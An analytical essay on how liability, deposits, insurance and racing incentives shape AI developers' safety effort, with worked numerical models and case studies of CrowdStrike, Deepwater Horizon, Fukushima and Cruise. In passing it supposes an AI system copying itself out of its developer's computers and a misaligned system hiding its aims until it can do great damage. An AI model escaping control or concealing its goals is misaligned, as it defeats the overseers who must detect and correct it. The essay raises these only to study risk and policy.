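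Suppose a product would bring in 10 and has a 5% chance of causing harm of 1,000, and any charge on the developer is capped at 10. The expected harm is 50, so society would be better off without the product. A charge on actual harm would cost the developer 10 with a probability of 5%, or 0.5 on average, so it would release the product and expect to keep 9.5. The cap would reduce a charge on expected harm from 50 to 10, but that would still take all the revenue and leave the developer with nothing to gain.

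If the chance of harm were 0.5%, the expected harm would be 5. The developer would pay 5 in advance, release the product and keep 5, and releasing it would also be right for society. The advance charge leads to the right decision because the cap matters only when expected harm exceeds revenue, and in this model such a product isn't worth selling.

However, this works only for the final release. In the May 2026 version of the paper, Guerreiro and colleagues show that when the cap binds during the trial, the developer runs too large a trial. Say each trial user pays 10 and adds expected harm of 50 to the public and 1 to the developer. Society then loses 41 per trial user, which the information from a small trial may justify. The developer pays the 10 in tax and loses only 1 per user, so it has little reason to keep the trial small.

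This exception could matter a great deal for AI, because the first trial may be the dangerous step. In the model, harm grows with the number of users, so a small trial is fairly safe. But a system that can copy itself out of the company's computers could do enormous damage after a trial with only a few users.

Liability also deters developers less when they think harm is unlikely, and Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society. If a developer puts the chance of causing the harm of 1,000 at 0.1% rather than 5%, it expects even an uncapped charge on actual harm to cost it 1 instead of 50. A regulator can instead charge developers in advance, using its own estimate of the risk. But to set that charge exactly right, the regulator also has to know how much the developer expects to suffer from its own product, and developers can lower the charge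 by pretending to be more worried than they are.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore prefer direct control. The regulator limits the size of the trial, looks at the results and approves the product or orders its withdrawal. The regulator needs a good estimate of the risk but doesn't need to know what the developer believes, and the method still works under limited liability. Guerreiro and colleagues evaluate every outcome using society's beliefs, so their model can't show what happens if the developer is right and the regulator is wrong.

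Developers sometimes limit a release without being told to. Guerreiro and colleagues mention Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about the risks. In their model, an unregulated developer restricts a release only if its own expected losses exceed what users would pay. Glasswing is some evidence that AI companies could themselves lose from harmful releases, although concern for the public could also explain the restriction.

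### A charge on whoever deploys

In Tan's game, the size of the disaster drops out of each player's decision because the leader and the follower both suffer it. Tan proposes a charge that only the leader would pay if its AGI proved unsafe. If the charge is P, the value at which somebody deploys becomes:

(I + (1 − π)P) / ((1 − 2S)π)

In the earlier example, deploying costs 1 (I), the chance of safety is 50% (π), the follower gets no share of the prize (S) and each player loses 10 in a disaster (D). Without a charge, somebody deploys once AGI is worth 2. A charge of 10 raises this threshold to 12, and a charge of 20 raises it to 22, the social threshold. Tan calls this the "double liability rule" because the charge has to be twice what each player loses.

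A charge of 10 is not enough, even though the leader would then bear 20 in a disaster, which is all the harm in the game and an internalized share of 100%. The leader would also lose 10 if it let its rival go first, so that part of its loss still cancels out and only the charge affects its decision. In a race with shared risk, a developer can therefore bear the entire harm and still deploy too early.

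The effect of liability also depends on who receives the money. Tan leaves the follower's payoff unchanged, as if the charge went to a government. If the leader instead paid the follower 10 as full compensation, the follower would lose nothing in a disaster. Waiting would then be safe, as it is under private risk, and a charge of 10 would be enough to raise the threshold to 22.

A charge of twice D is too small if the disaster also hurts outsiders. If they lose 80, as in the opening example, the charge has to be 100 to reach the social threshold of 102.

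A smaller charge is enough if the players share the prize. If the follower received a quarter of the value of a safe AGI, a charge of 9 would have the same effect as a charge of 20 does when the winner takes everything. With a share of about 45%, no charge would be needed. Tan recommends combining the charge with prize sharing, since a large prize could otherwise make even a heavy charge worth paying.

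The developer would have to put up the money before deploying, because after a global disaster there might be nobody left to pay or collect. Tan suggests an independent escrow account or a catastrophe bond, in which a separate legal entity holds the money. The developer would forfeit the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster followed.

This deposit differs from the charge in the formula, which the leader pays only if the AGI is unsafe. If an uncertified leader is certain to lose its deposit, a deposit of 10 raises the threshold to 22, as does a 50% chance of losing 20. The deposit then equals the expected harm, much like the advance charge in Guerreiro and colleagues' model. But a developer with a certificate would lose nothing, so safety would depend on how good the certifier was.

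Tan acknowledges that no company or state could post twice the cost of global ruin. A smaller deposit would still raise the threshold somewhat, and for survivable disasters the full amount might be affordable. Tan also argues that the same flaw could cause either a survivable disaster or a fatal one. A developer can't tell in advance which, so a deposit that makes it more careful about one also reduces the risk of the other.

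That is plausible for precautions that work against both. It is less convincing as an answer to a race between the United States and China, where each side might gladly give up a deposit for strategic dominance. Also, no authority above the two countries could make them post one.

### Near misses and compulsory insurance

An AI catastrophe could cause more damage than anyone could pay for afterwards. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil therefore proposes that courts impose punitive damages, meaning payments beyond compensation, when an AI system causes a limited harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. The extra payment would cover the larger risk that the developer took. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would allow them here without either.

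Suppose a system has a 1% chance of causing a near miss with harm of 1, and a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe with harm of 1,000. The expected harm from the catastrophe is 0.1. To collect that amount through near misses, a court would have to add 10 to the ordinary compensation of 1. The developer would then expect to pay 0.11, which equals the total expected harm. A firm worth 20 could pay 11 after a near miss, but not 1,000 after a catastrophe.

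If the catastrophe would do harm of 100,000, the extra payment would have to be 1,000, and the firm would again be unable to pay it. Weil would therefore also require developers of advanced AI to carry liability insurance. An insurer can pay larger claims and has a reason to charge careless developers more, which would give developers a reason to be careful before anything goes wrong.

Both proposals depend on probabilities that nobody knows. After a near miss, a court would have to estimate how likely a catastrophe had been, and if its estimate were ten times too high, the extra payment would be too. Courts and insurers have long records of car crashes to work from, but none of AI catastrophes. Any serious attempt to charge for expected harm, including an advance tax, has the same difficulty. Charging nothing treats the risk as zero, which is surely worse than a rough guess.

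A bigger problem, at least for misalignment, is that near misses may not be a good guide to catastrophic risk. A developer could avoid punitive damages by fixing the failures that people notice while leaving more dangerous ones unfixed. A system that hid its aims until it could do great damage might cause no near misses, so its developer would pay nothing.

American law is also an obstacle. The US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. The extra payment in the example is exactly ten times the compensation, and the multiple would be far higher for larger catastrophes. Some states, including California and New York, don't let companies insure against punitive damages, so the two proposals could conflict unless the law changed.

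Insurers may also be unwilling to cover AI catastrophes, because one could produce claims from everywhere at once. They can cover house fires because few of their customers' houses burn down at the same time. Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI from corporate policies. If the government made insurance compulsory and nobody offered it, the requirement would amount to a ban. Some people would welcome a ban on the most dangerous systems, but an insurance requirement isn't meant to impose one.

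Liability is also hard to apply to rivals abroad. If only the American player in Tan's game faced the charge of 20, it would wait until AGI was worth 22, but its Chinese rival would still deploy at 2, and both countries would face the same 50% chance of disaster as before. A country can apply its liability rules to every company that sells there, but it can't do much about a foreign government that wants the technology for its own use.

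Finally, liability can deter developers from releasing products that would do more good than harm. A developer may have to pay for all the harm its product does, but it rarely collects all the benefit.

### When paying for all the harm is too much or too little

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, calculate how much liability a monopolist should face when consumers keep part of the benefit. A safe technology earns the firm 1 and gives consumers an additional benefit of C. An unsafe one does total harm of D, of which the firm pays L. The firm's interests match society's when:

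L = D / (1 + C)

Suppose D is 10 and C is 4, so the firm collects a fifth of the benefit. It should then pay a fifth of the harm, or 2. In a single period without testing, both the firm and society would want to deploy if the chance that the technology is unsafe is below 33%. If the firm had to pay the full 10, it would deploy only if that chance were below 9%. At a risk of 20%, it would hold back a technology with an expected benefit of 4 and an expected harm of 2.

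Guerreiro and colleagues conclude instead that a developer with the same beliefs as society should pay for all the harm to the public. This is because the monopolist in their model charges users the full value of the product. Real AI companies probably capture much less of that value, but the benefits they don't capture would have to be enormous to justify a large discount on liability for a global catastrophe.

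The level of liability that is right for a monopolist may still be too low for competitors. Choi and colleagues next let two firms choose between deploying now and testing for a period first. If only one firm deploys now and its technology is safe, that firm keeps more than half of the market when its rival arrives. The two technologies may share flaws, since many AI systems build on similar models. If a technology proves unsafe, its firm withdraws it after one period.

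Take the same D, C and L as before, and suppose that each technology has a 35% chance of being unsafe and that testing would reveal any flaw. Suppose also that an early firm keeps 80% of the market, that the correlation between the two risks is 0.5 and that both periods count equally. Choi and colleagues' formulas then give these expected profits:

| | Expected profit of each firm |
|---|---|
| Both test first | 0.38 |
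| Both deploy at once | 0.36 |

Both firms and society would be better off if the firms tested first. But the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, because one that deploys at once might secure the larger share of the market. Choi and colleagues call this a "race to the bottom". It happens even though L is at the level that makes the firms' joint interests match society's.

A larger advantage for the first firm makes this outcome more likely. A higher correlation between the risks does too, because a firm with a safe technology is then more likely to have a rival whose technology is also safe, and to have to share the market with it. Fear of missing out can also turn the choice into a coordination game, in which each firm deploys early only because it expects the other to.

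Higher liability could offset the pressure to race. In this example, raising L from 2 to about 2.8 would make testing first the better choice whatever the rival did. The extra amount depends on the size of the first firm's advantage, which a court assessing damages would have no obvious reason to consider. Choi and colleagues suggest reducing that advantage directly and making AI systems less alike. They think governments may have few ways of doing either, which may justify direct risk-based regulation such as the EU's AI Act.

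Competition can also make firms too slow. If testing is unreliable and the technologies have the same flaws, a firm can learn about its own technology's flaws by letting its rival deploy first. Both may then wait even when deploying would raise their joint profits. This delay is a loss for ordinary products, but Choi and colleagues find that when the potential harm to society is large, it is usually best for nobody to deploy in the first period.

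## How the internalized share changes safety effort

The race models differ in so many ways that it's hard to tell which of their results depend on who bears the harm. The example below, invented for illustration and simple enough to solve by hand, keeps one race fixed and changes only the losses.

### One race with adjustable losses

Two equally capable developers each choose a safety level between 0 and 1. If they choose the same level, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one chooses a lower level than the other, its chance of winning rises by k times the difference. For example, if k is 2, a developer whose safety level is 0.01 below its rival's has a 52% chance of winning.

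The winner's safety level is the probability that its system works. If the system works, the winner gets the prize, V, and the loser gets nothing. If it fails, it causes a disaster with total harm D. The winner bears a share a of that harm, called the internalized share, so its own loss is aD. The loser bears a share b, and outsiders bear the rest.

Suppose both developers choose the same safety level, s, and one of them lowers its level by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by kε. If it wins, it can expect sV − (1 − s)aD, and if it loses, it can expect −(1 − s)bD. The gain from the cut is therefore:

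kε × [sV − (1 − s)(a − b)D]

The cut also has a cost. Half the time the developer would have won anyway, and its system is now more likely to fail by ε. Each failure replaces a gain of V with a loss of aD, so the expected cost is ε(V + aD)/2. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal, which gives:

s = [(V + aD)/(2k) + (a − b)D] / [V + (a − b)D]

If the result is above 1, both developers choose complete safety.

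When a and b are both zero, the winner loses only its prize in a disaster, and s is 1/(2k). Armstrong and colleagues get the same result for two teams with an enmity of 1, if k is 1/μ. Their formula for lower enmity also matches the example when a disaster hurts both developers equally. If each developer's own loss equals one prize, the corresponding enmity is 0.5.

### Why own loss matters more than the share

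With k at 2 and total harm of ten prizes, the developers choose these safety levels:

| Internalized share | Own loss, in prizes | Safety if the rival loses nothing | Safety if the rival loses as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.275 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.375 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Developers are more careful when they bear more of the loss themselves, whether risk is private or shared. If the internalized share rises from zero to 5%, the probability of disaster falls from 75% to 42% under private risk and to about 63% under shared risk.

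The internalized share affects safety effort only through the developer's own loss, which is the share multiplied by the total harm. If the total harm were 100 prizes instead of ten, a developer with a 1% share would lose one prize, and the developers would choose the safety levels in the 10% row. A developer that bears 100% of a harm worth a tenth of a prize chooses a safety level of only 0.34. A developer with a low internalized share can therefore still take great care, provided that the disaster is large and the developer really would lose its share.

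Complete safety requires an own loss of 2k − 1 prizes, which is three prizes here. The figure is the same in both columns because a completely safe rival poses no risk of disaster. The required loss depends heavily on how much cutting corners helps. If k were 5, each developer would need to lose nine prizes before choosing complete safety, and if k were 0.5, both would choose it with no own loss.

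Many developers don't have assets worth three times the prize. Suppose limited liability or a lack of other assets caps a developer's loss at V. Safety then rises no higher than 0.75 under private risk and 0.50 under shared risk, however large D is. If total harm were 1,000 times the prize, nearly all of it would fall on outsiders, and the developers would still run a 25% risk of causing it under private risk, or 50% under shared risk.

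### Why hurting the rival makes the race more dangerous

In the 10% row, the responsible developer loses one prize whether or not its rival suffers too. But if 10% of the harm moves from outsiders to the rival, the developers take less care even though together they bear more of the harm, and the probability of disaster doubles from 25% to 50%.

As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, sharing the disaster makes losing the race worse, so each developer gives up more safety to avoid losing. The effect grows with the rival's share of the harm. With the internalized share still at 10%, safety is 0.67 if the rival bears 5% of the harm and 0.50 if it bears 10%. If the rival bears 15%, more than the responsible developer does, neither developer takes any care. Something like this could happen between hostile states if one side's failed weapon mainly hit the other.

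The gamma test in *To regulate or not* barely registered this effect in short races, because a careful loser had little left to lose.

Developers' expected payoffs also differ between the two columns. Under private risk, each developer can expect an eighth of a prize when its own loss from a disaster is zero, a quarter when that loss equals one prize, and half when it equals three. Developers do better when they would lose more in a disaster, because their rival is then more cautious too. A developer could therefore support a strict liability rule purely out of self-interest, as long as the rule also applied to its rival.

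Under shared risk, if a catastrophe would make each developer lose the equivalent of one prize, each expects to lose a quarter of a prize on average. That loss is large enough to hurt both developers but too small to make them act safely. Even the eventual winner has an expected payoff of zero before it knows whether its system works. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that firms in crowded markets race for something of negative value, and in this example the same thing happens with only two developers.

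### Why the shared loss cancels out in one place only

Tan concludes that the size of a shared disaster has no effect on the race, but in the table a larger shared disaster makes developers safer. Both results are correct because a developer's loss enters two separate decisions and cancels out of only one.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, a disaster costs each developer 100 no matter who causes it, and both developers choose a safety level of 0.50. The winner can expect 50 from the prize minus 50 from the disaster, or 0, while the loser can expect −50. Winning is therefore worth 50 more than losing. If a disaster cost each developer 1,000 instead, the winner could expect −450 and the loser −500 at the same safety level, so winning would still be worth 50 more than losing.

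Now suppose one developer considers adding one percentage point of safety. This lowers its chance of winning by two percentage points, which reduces its expected payoff by 2% of 50, or 1. In the half of races that it wins, its system is one percentage point less likely to turn a gain of 100 into a loss of 100, which raises its expected payoff by 1. The two effects cancel, so the developer has no reason to change. If the loss were 1,000, the lower chance of winning would still reduce the expected payoff by 1, but the added safety would raise it by 5.5, so the developer would take more care.

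The shared loss doesn't change a player's incentive to win, but it does affect the incentive to win safely. Players in Tan's game can't choose how much effort to put into safety, so only the incentive to win exists there.

Tan leaves players' own investments in safety to later work and expects these investments to help explain why rivals come to see themselves as the safer side. They would also make the size of the disaster matter again in the game. If fear of a larger loss led both players to raise their chance of safety from 50% to 80%, the value at which somebody deploys would fall from 2 to 1.25 in Tan's formula, because a safer AGI is more likely to deliver the prize. A worse shared disaster could then lead to deployment at a lower value, but with a much safer system.

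A shared loss also deters developers who can end the danger by stopping. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that advance a technology until each decides to stop for good. Developing the technology further risks a catastrophe that would end both firms' profits, but using what they have already built is safe.

Once one firm has stopped, the other causes all the remaining danger. It continues only while another step raises its profits by more than the hazard takes away. For example, it would continue if a year of development raised profits by 5% and carried a 3% hazard, but would stop if the hazard were 6%. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, no equilibrium goes past the point where the hazard outweighs the growth in profits from moving ahead of an equally advanced rival. This is because a firm that stops there knows its rival will want to stop too.

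### When only one developer has much to lose

Real competitors rarely have equal amounts at stake. An established company may have a profitable business that a disaster would destroy, while a start-up has little besides its hopes of winning. In the example, suppose one developer would lose two prizes in a disaster and the other nothing. The average own loss is one prize, as in the 10% row, but the outcome is much worse:

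| | Safety of the developer with two prizes to lose | Safety of the developer with nothing to lose | Chance that the first one wins | Probability of disaster | Probability of disaster if each has one prize to lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster hurts only its maker | 0.69 | 0.47 | 6% | 52% | 25% |
| Each suffers its own loss, whoever causes the disaster | 0.39 | 0.32 | 36% | 65% | 50% |

Under private risk, the developer with a lot to lose almost drops out of the race and leaves it to the careless developer, which has less to lose. Under shared risk, dropping out would not protect it, so it cuts its safety to keep up. If both stood to lose twice the value of the prize, they would choose a safety level of 0.75 under shared risk. The developer with less to lose largely sets the level of safety for both, which limits what a liability rule can achieve if it reaches only one of them.

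*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies a related race in which a disaster may be more costly for some players than for others. Each player buys computing power and divides it between performance, which helps it win, and safety. If a disaster happens, every player bears its own cost, whoever caused it.

Jensen and colleagues find that, for many combinations of assumptions, subsidising computing power for the player less worried about a disaster is safer than subsidising it for the more worried one. Subsidising the more worried player pushes its rival to cut corners to keep up. If the less worried player gets the subsidy instead, it faces less pressure, and its rival won't sacrifice as much safety to compete. The finding comes from solving the model numerically at many points, and it reverses under some assumptions, especially when better performance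 makes safety much harder to achieve.

### When care costs more than speed

In the two-developer example, taking care only slows a developer down, and speed affects only who wins. Everyone would therefore be best off if both developers chose complete safety, since anything less adds risk with no overall benefit. Real safety work also uses money, staff and computing power. Jensen and colleagues include such a cost, because developers must pay for the computing power they use for safety.

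Suppose that, in the example, complete safety costs each developer a fifth of the prize and lower levels cost proportionately less. If each developer's own loss from a catastrophe equals one prize, safety falls from 0.75 to 0.70 under private risk and from 0.50 to 0.40 under shared risk. The own loss needed for developers to choose complete safety rises from 3 prizes to 3.4.

In Jensen and colleagues' main version, a player can also cause a disaster without winning, so even a likely loser has a reason to be careful. That reason is missing when only the winner's system can fail.

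A government or the developers themselves could make winning less important instead of increasing a developer's own loss. Bova and colleagues study a windfall clause, a commitment by developers to donate a large part of any extremely high profits to good causes. Suppose the winner loses only its prize in a disaster, and both developers have promised to donate half of the prize. If they value the donation as much as winning the same amount, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives a safety level of 0.50 instead of 0.25. An own loss equal to one prize achieves the same level under shared risk. If they value the donation only half as much, the safety level is 0.375.

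Bova and colleagues find that firms gain most from such a clause when the race is most dangerous. But the winner would have to keep its promise after becoming extremely powerful, and Bova and colleagues recognise that it might be able to disrupt any legal proceedings against it.

The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han gives reason to doubt that real developers would respond to a larger loss of their own as smoothly as these formulas imply. Players responded more to their rivals' moves than to the size of the risk. The researchers therefore suggest that policy aim to reduce competitive pressure and promote cooperation, rather than address only individual risk.

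### How three labs weigh a month of delay

Gan estimates how much of a race comes from the wish to win and how much from losses that developers ignore. The model, from November 2026, follows three AI labs from when AI automates machine learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Another 5% always goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

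If all three labs put 50% into capability research, they finish in 18 months with a 75% probability of catastrophe. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three, so each lab would lose everything it has.

The labs can take more care only by slowing down. Delay gives safety knowledge time to build up before each new level of capability, and in the model a year of safety research lowers the hazard at every later level by about 64%. Delay also means spending more months with dangerous systems, but in Gan's main scenario the benefit is larger.

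Gan defines a lab's hurdle as the minimum amount by which a month of delay must make the industry safer before the lab will accept it. This safety gain is measured as a reduction in the cumulative hazard, which is the monthly hazard added up over the whole period. A hurdle of 1% means that a month of delay by all three labs must lower the cumulative hazard by at least 0.01.

If the three labs decide together, a month of delay slows them all equally and leaves each lab's chance of winning unchanged. Their only loss is that their profits arrive a month later, which lowers the value of those profits by 0.25%, so the hurdle is also 0.25%.

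A lab that slows down alone removes only a third as much hazard as all three would together. All three benefit, but the lab counts only its own benefit. Even if speed didn't affect who wins, the lab would accept the 0.25% loss only if a month of delay by everyone removed a hazard of at least 0.75%. This hazard externality amounts to an internalized share of one-third, counting only harm to the labs.

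In a contest, the lab that slows down also becomes less likely to win the prize, so it loses another 2.5% of the prize's value per month, for a total of 2.75%. If the lab counted the benefit to all three labs, a benefit of 2.75% per month would be enough to justify slowing down. Since it counts only a third of the benefit, the threshold is three times as high, or about 8.3%.

| What each lab considers | Hurdle per month of delay | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
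|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three labs' losses, no contest | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Its own losses, no contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| All three labs' losses, with a contest | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Its own losses, with a contest | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |

The 8.3% hurdle is very high. At the racing speed, a lab won't slow down unless a month of delay by everyone would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to below about 73%.

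Additional labs raise the hurdle further, because each lab bears a smaller part of the labs' losses and has more rivals to take the prize from. With two labs, the hurdle is 5.0% and the probability of catastrophe is 53%. With four, the hurdle is 10.6% and the probability is 81%. These figures assume that an extra lab brings its own computing power but doesn't by itself make the industry more dangerous. If each lab instead adds its own danger, the labs may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

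One lab's restraint does little to reduce the probability of catastrophe. If a single lab cuts its capability research to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the probability falls to 57%. This drop is 27% of the reduction the labs would achieve if they all followed the same rule.

### Why the contest's part depends on the order

Coordination lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, from 75% to 6%. To work out how much of this gap the contest explains, Gan removes the contest and the hazard externality one at a time.

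Removing both the contest and the hazard externality lowers the probability by 69 points, from 75% to 6%. The contest's share of that drop depends on which is removed first. If the contest is removed first, the probability falls to 12%, so the contest accounts for 63 points, or 91% of the drop. If the hazard externality is removed first, the probability falls to 33%, and the contest accounts for only the remaining 27 points, or 39%. The average of the two shares is 65%.

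The order in which the two forces are removed matters because their effects multiply. Counting only a third of the hazard triples the effect of every private reason to hurry, including the prize. Removing either force therefore removes much of the other's effect too, and this shared effect is attributed to whichever force is removed first. If labs counted each other's losses in full, the probability of catastrophe would fall by more than half even with the contest unchanged, although the 91% figure alone would make the internalized share look almost irrelevant.

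Ordinary liability couldn't produce that result because a catastrophe would leave the labs unable to pay each other. Charging them in advance could come closer to it.

Gan finds that open source could remove both forces if every lab immediately published everything it learned about making models more capable. No lab could then get ahead, which would end the contest. Each lab's research would also speed up all three labs, so a lab would weigh the time it saved everyone against the danger it added for everyone, as a common rule does.

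In practice, labs publish with delays and keep some research private. Gan also points out that publishing would help foreign rivals. The model is about misaligned AI, so it leaves out how published methods could help people misuse the technology.

### How far to trust the numbers

Gan takes several inputs from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from August 2026. They include the 18 months, the 75% risk, the three companies and a risk of about 40% under strict regulation, which Gan uses to work out how effective safety research is. AI Futures Project offers these numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about how fast AI will advance and how hard it will be to align.

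Gan assumes that racing labs put 50% of their computing power into capability research, then sets the strength of the contest to produce that share. This strength isn't based on evidence about real markets either, and it has to make up whatever part of the share the other forces don't account for. In the fitted model, a one-year head start over two equally advanced rivals raises a lab's chance of winning from 33% to 55%, which seems plausible. But if the contest were half as decisive, the labs would put only 8% into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe would be 49%.

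The contest also accounts for less of the gap if AI is less dangerous. When Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap if it is counted first and 20% if it is counted second. The average is 44%, so the hazard externality accounts for the larger share. If the probability is below about 12%, impatience for profits and the hazard externality would push labs past the assumed speed even without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates are 5% to 10%, although these aren't estimates for a race at full speed.

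The results also depend on holding safety research at 5% of computing power. Labs in the model gain nothing from serving customers, so they would move that computing power into safety if they could. Gan tests the restriction by setting the safety share at 25% for every lab. The labs respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 54%. The labs also speed up when safety research becomes 25% more productive, so the risk falls from 75% to 66%, rather than to the 63% it would reach at an unchanged speed. Measures that make development safer can therefore lose part of their benefit if nothing limits speed.

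The model leaves out losses to outsiders, so even the 6% risk under coordination reflects only the labs' interests. Suppose outsiders would lose nine times as much as the three labs combined. Even with the contest at full strength, if each lab had to count all of that harm as well as its rivals' losses, its hurdle would fall from 8.3% to about 0.28%, close to the coordinated level. But no lab could bear a loss that large, because it would be ten times the value of the whole industry.

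## How much developers would pay for accidents and misuse

The internalized share is an assumption in a race model, but past accidents give a rough idea of its real size. It can be estimated by dividing the responsible firm's losses, in payments, fines and reduced value, by the total harm. Few AI accidents have done enough harm to measure, so most of the cases here come from other industries.

| Accident | What the firm lost | Total harm | Loss divided by harm | Plausible range |
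|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | $155 million | $5.4 billion | 3% | 1% to 12% |
| Deepwater Horizon oil spill, 2010 | $44 billion | $51 billion | 86% | 43% to 121% |
| Fukushima nuclear accident, 2011 | ¥3.1 trillion | ¥21.5 trillion | 15% | 4% to 74% |
| Cruise robotaxi accident, 2023 | $12 million | $10 million | 120% | 60% to 5,000% |

A result above 100% means that the firm lost more than its victims did.

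### CrowdStrike and the contract limit

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates that Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly. Healthcare companies lost about $1.9 billion of this and airlines about $860 million, according to Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024).

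CrowdStrike reported about $95 million in costs from the incident over the three quarters to April 2025. It had also forecast about $60 million in lost revenue from the concessions it offered customers. The two total about $155 million, or 2.9% of $5.4 billion.

Contracts that cap liability are probably the main reason the figure is low. Delta Air Lines says it lost $500 million, but CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that its contract capped the company's liability in the single-digit millions. In 2025 a judge in Georgia let Delta pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass, which might get around the cap. If Delta recovered everything, the share would rise to about 12%. But the $5.4 billion estimate leaves out smaller firms, foreign firms and stranded passengers. If the full harm was twice as large, the share would fall to 1.4%.

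The victims' own insurers paid more than CrowdStrike did. Parametrix expected them to cover 10% to 20% of the losses, and the analytics firm CyberCube estimated they would pay $400 million to $1.5 billion, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Even the lowest of these estimates is more than twice CrowdStrike's reported costs.

Some payments may also be undisclosed. In Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*, an insurer argues that it owes United Airlines nothing because third parties have already compensated the airline in full. If CrowdStrike was one of them, it bore a larger share of the losses than its accounts suggest. However, the insurer has a financial interest in making this argument.

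CrowdStrike's market value fell by about $30 billion in two weeks, more than five times the estimated harm, but its share price had roughly recovered by the end of 2024. A manager who cares about next month's share price has much more to fear from an accident like this than one who plans to hold the shares for years.

### Deepwater Horizon and the firm that could pay

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people, and oil from BP's well flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. By July 2016, BP put its total cost at $61.6 billion before tax and $44 billion after tax. Taxpayers bore the difference, because BP could deduct much of what it paid from its taxable income.

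The harm is harder to add up. The clean-up cost about $14 billion, and people and businesses received roughly $20 billion for their losses. Bishop and colleagues (2017), in *Putting a Value on Injuries to Natural Assets*, put the damage to nature at $17.2 billion by surveying American households on what they would pay to prevent a similar spill. The total is about $51 billion. BP's loss equals 86% of that after tax and 121% before tax. If the real harm was twice as large, the after-tax share falls to 43%. Using compensation to measure harm is also somewhat circular, and it misses anyone who lost money but couldn't claim.

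BP paid so much partly because it could afford to and partly because of the law. American courts usually don't award damages in negligence cases for purely financial losses, such as a hotel's lost bookings, but the Oil Pollution Act makes an exception for oil spills. The act capped these damages at $75 million, but BP waived the cap under heavy political pressure and promised a $20 billion fund. The cap doesn't protect a company that was grossly negligent, as a court later found BP to be. No similar law would cover an AI accident that shut down a city's businesses.

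### Fukushima and the state rescue

Japanese law made the Tokyo Electric Power Company liable without limit for the 2011 accident at its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, but required it to hold only ¥120 billion in financial security for the site. In 2016 the government estimated the cost of the accident at ¥21.5 trillion, about 180 times as much.

TEPCO nominally bears ¥15.9 trillion of this total, or 74%, but the state kept the company from failing with interest-free funding and took a majority of its voting rights in 2012. The state was supposed to raise about ¥4 trillion of TEPCO's part by eventually selling its shares in the company at a profit, and much of the rest has to come from decades of electricity sales.

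The loss to TEPCO's shareholders is a better measure of what the company stood to lose. Its shares were worth about ¥3.5 trillion the day before the earthquake and ¥0.3 trillion a year later. The loss of about ¥3.1 trillion is 15% of the government's cost estimate. In 2019 the Japan Center for Economic Research, a private institute, estimated the total cost at ¥35 trillion to ¥81 trillion, which would lower the share to 4% to 9%.

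TEPCO's owners lost about 90% of their investment and still bore only a small part of the harm. This is the limited liability problem from the economics of "judgment proof" firms, and it arose even though Japanese law did not cap TEPCO's liability. The managers fared better than the owners. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the company ¥13 trillion, but a higher court overturned the order in 2025.

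### Cruise and the regulator that could stop it

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Cruise reportedly paid her between $8 million and $12 million. It also paid about $2.1 million in fines to three public authorities.

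If the harm was worth $10 million, Cruise's direct payments came to about 120% of it. If her injuries were worth twice that, the figure is about 60%. The indirect losses were much larger. Three weeks after the accident, California suspended Cruise's permits, in part because the company hadn't been open with regulators about the dragging. Cruise took its cars off the road, its chief executive resigned, and GM booked about $500 million in restructuring costs, or 50 times the $10 million estimate of the harm.

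GM gave up on robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. The accident was not the only cause, since Cruise was already losing billions and had strong competition, and the concealment probably cost Cruise more than the collision itself.

### What the cases imply for AI developers

An AI developer's contracts put it in a position more like CrowdStrike's than BP's. OpenAI's standard consumer terms, for example, limit its liability to the greater of $100 or what the customer paid in the previous year. Large customers can negotiate better terms, and a contract can't bind people who never signed one. But people outside the contract may have no claim if their loss is only financial, so many victims of a large AI failure could recover nothing.

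Developers are much more likely to pay when the victims are known and their injuries are visible. The Cruise accident had one victim, a video and a clear sequence of events. If an AI system caused slightly worse medical decisions in thousands of hospitals, the harm could be far greater, but few patients could show that they were among those harmed.

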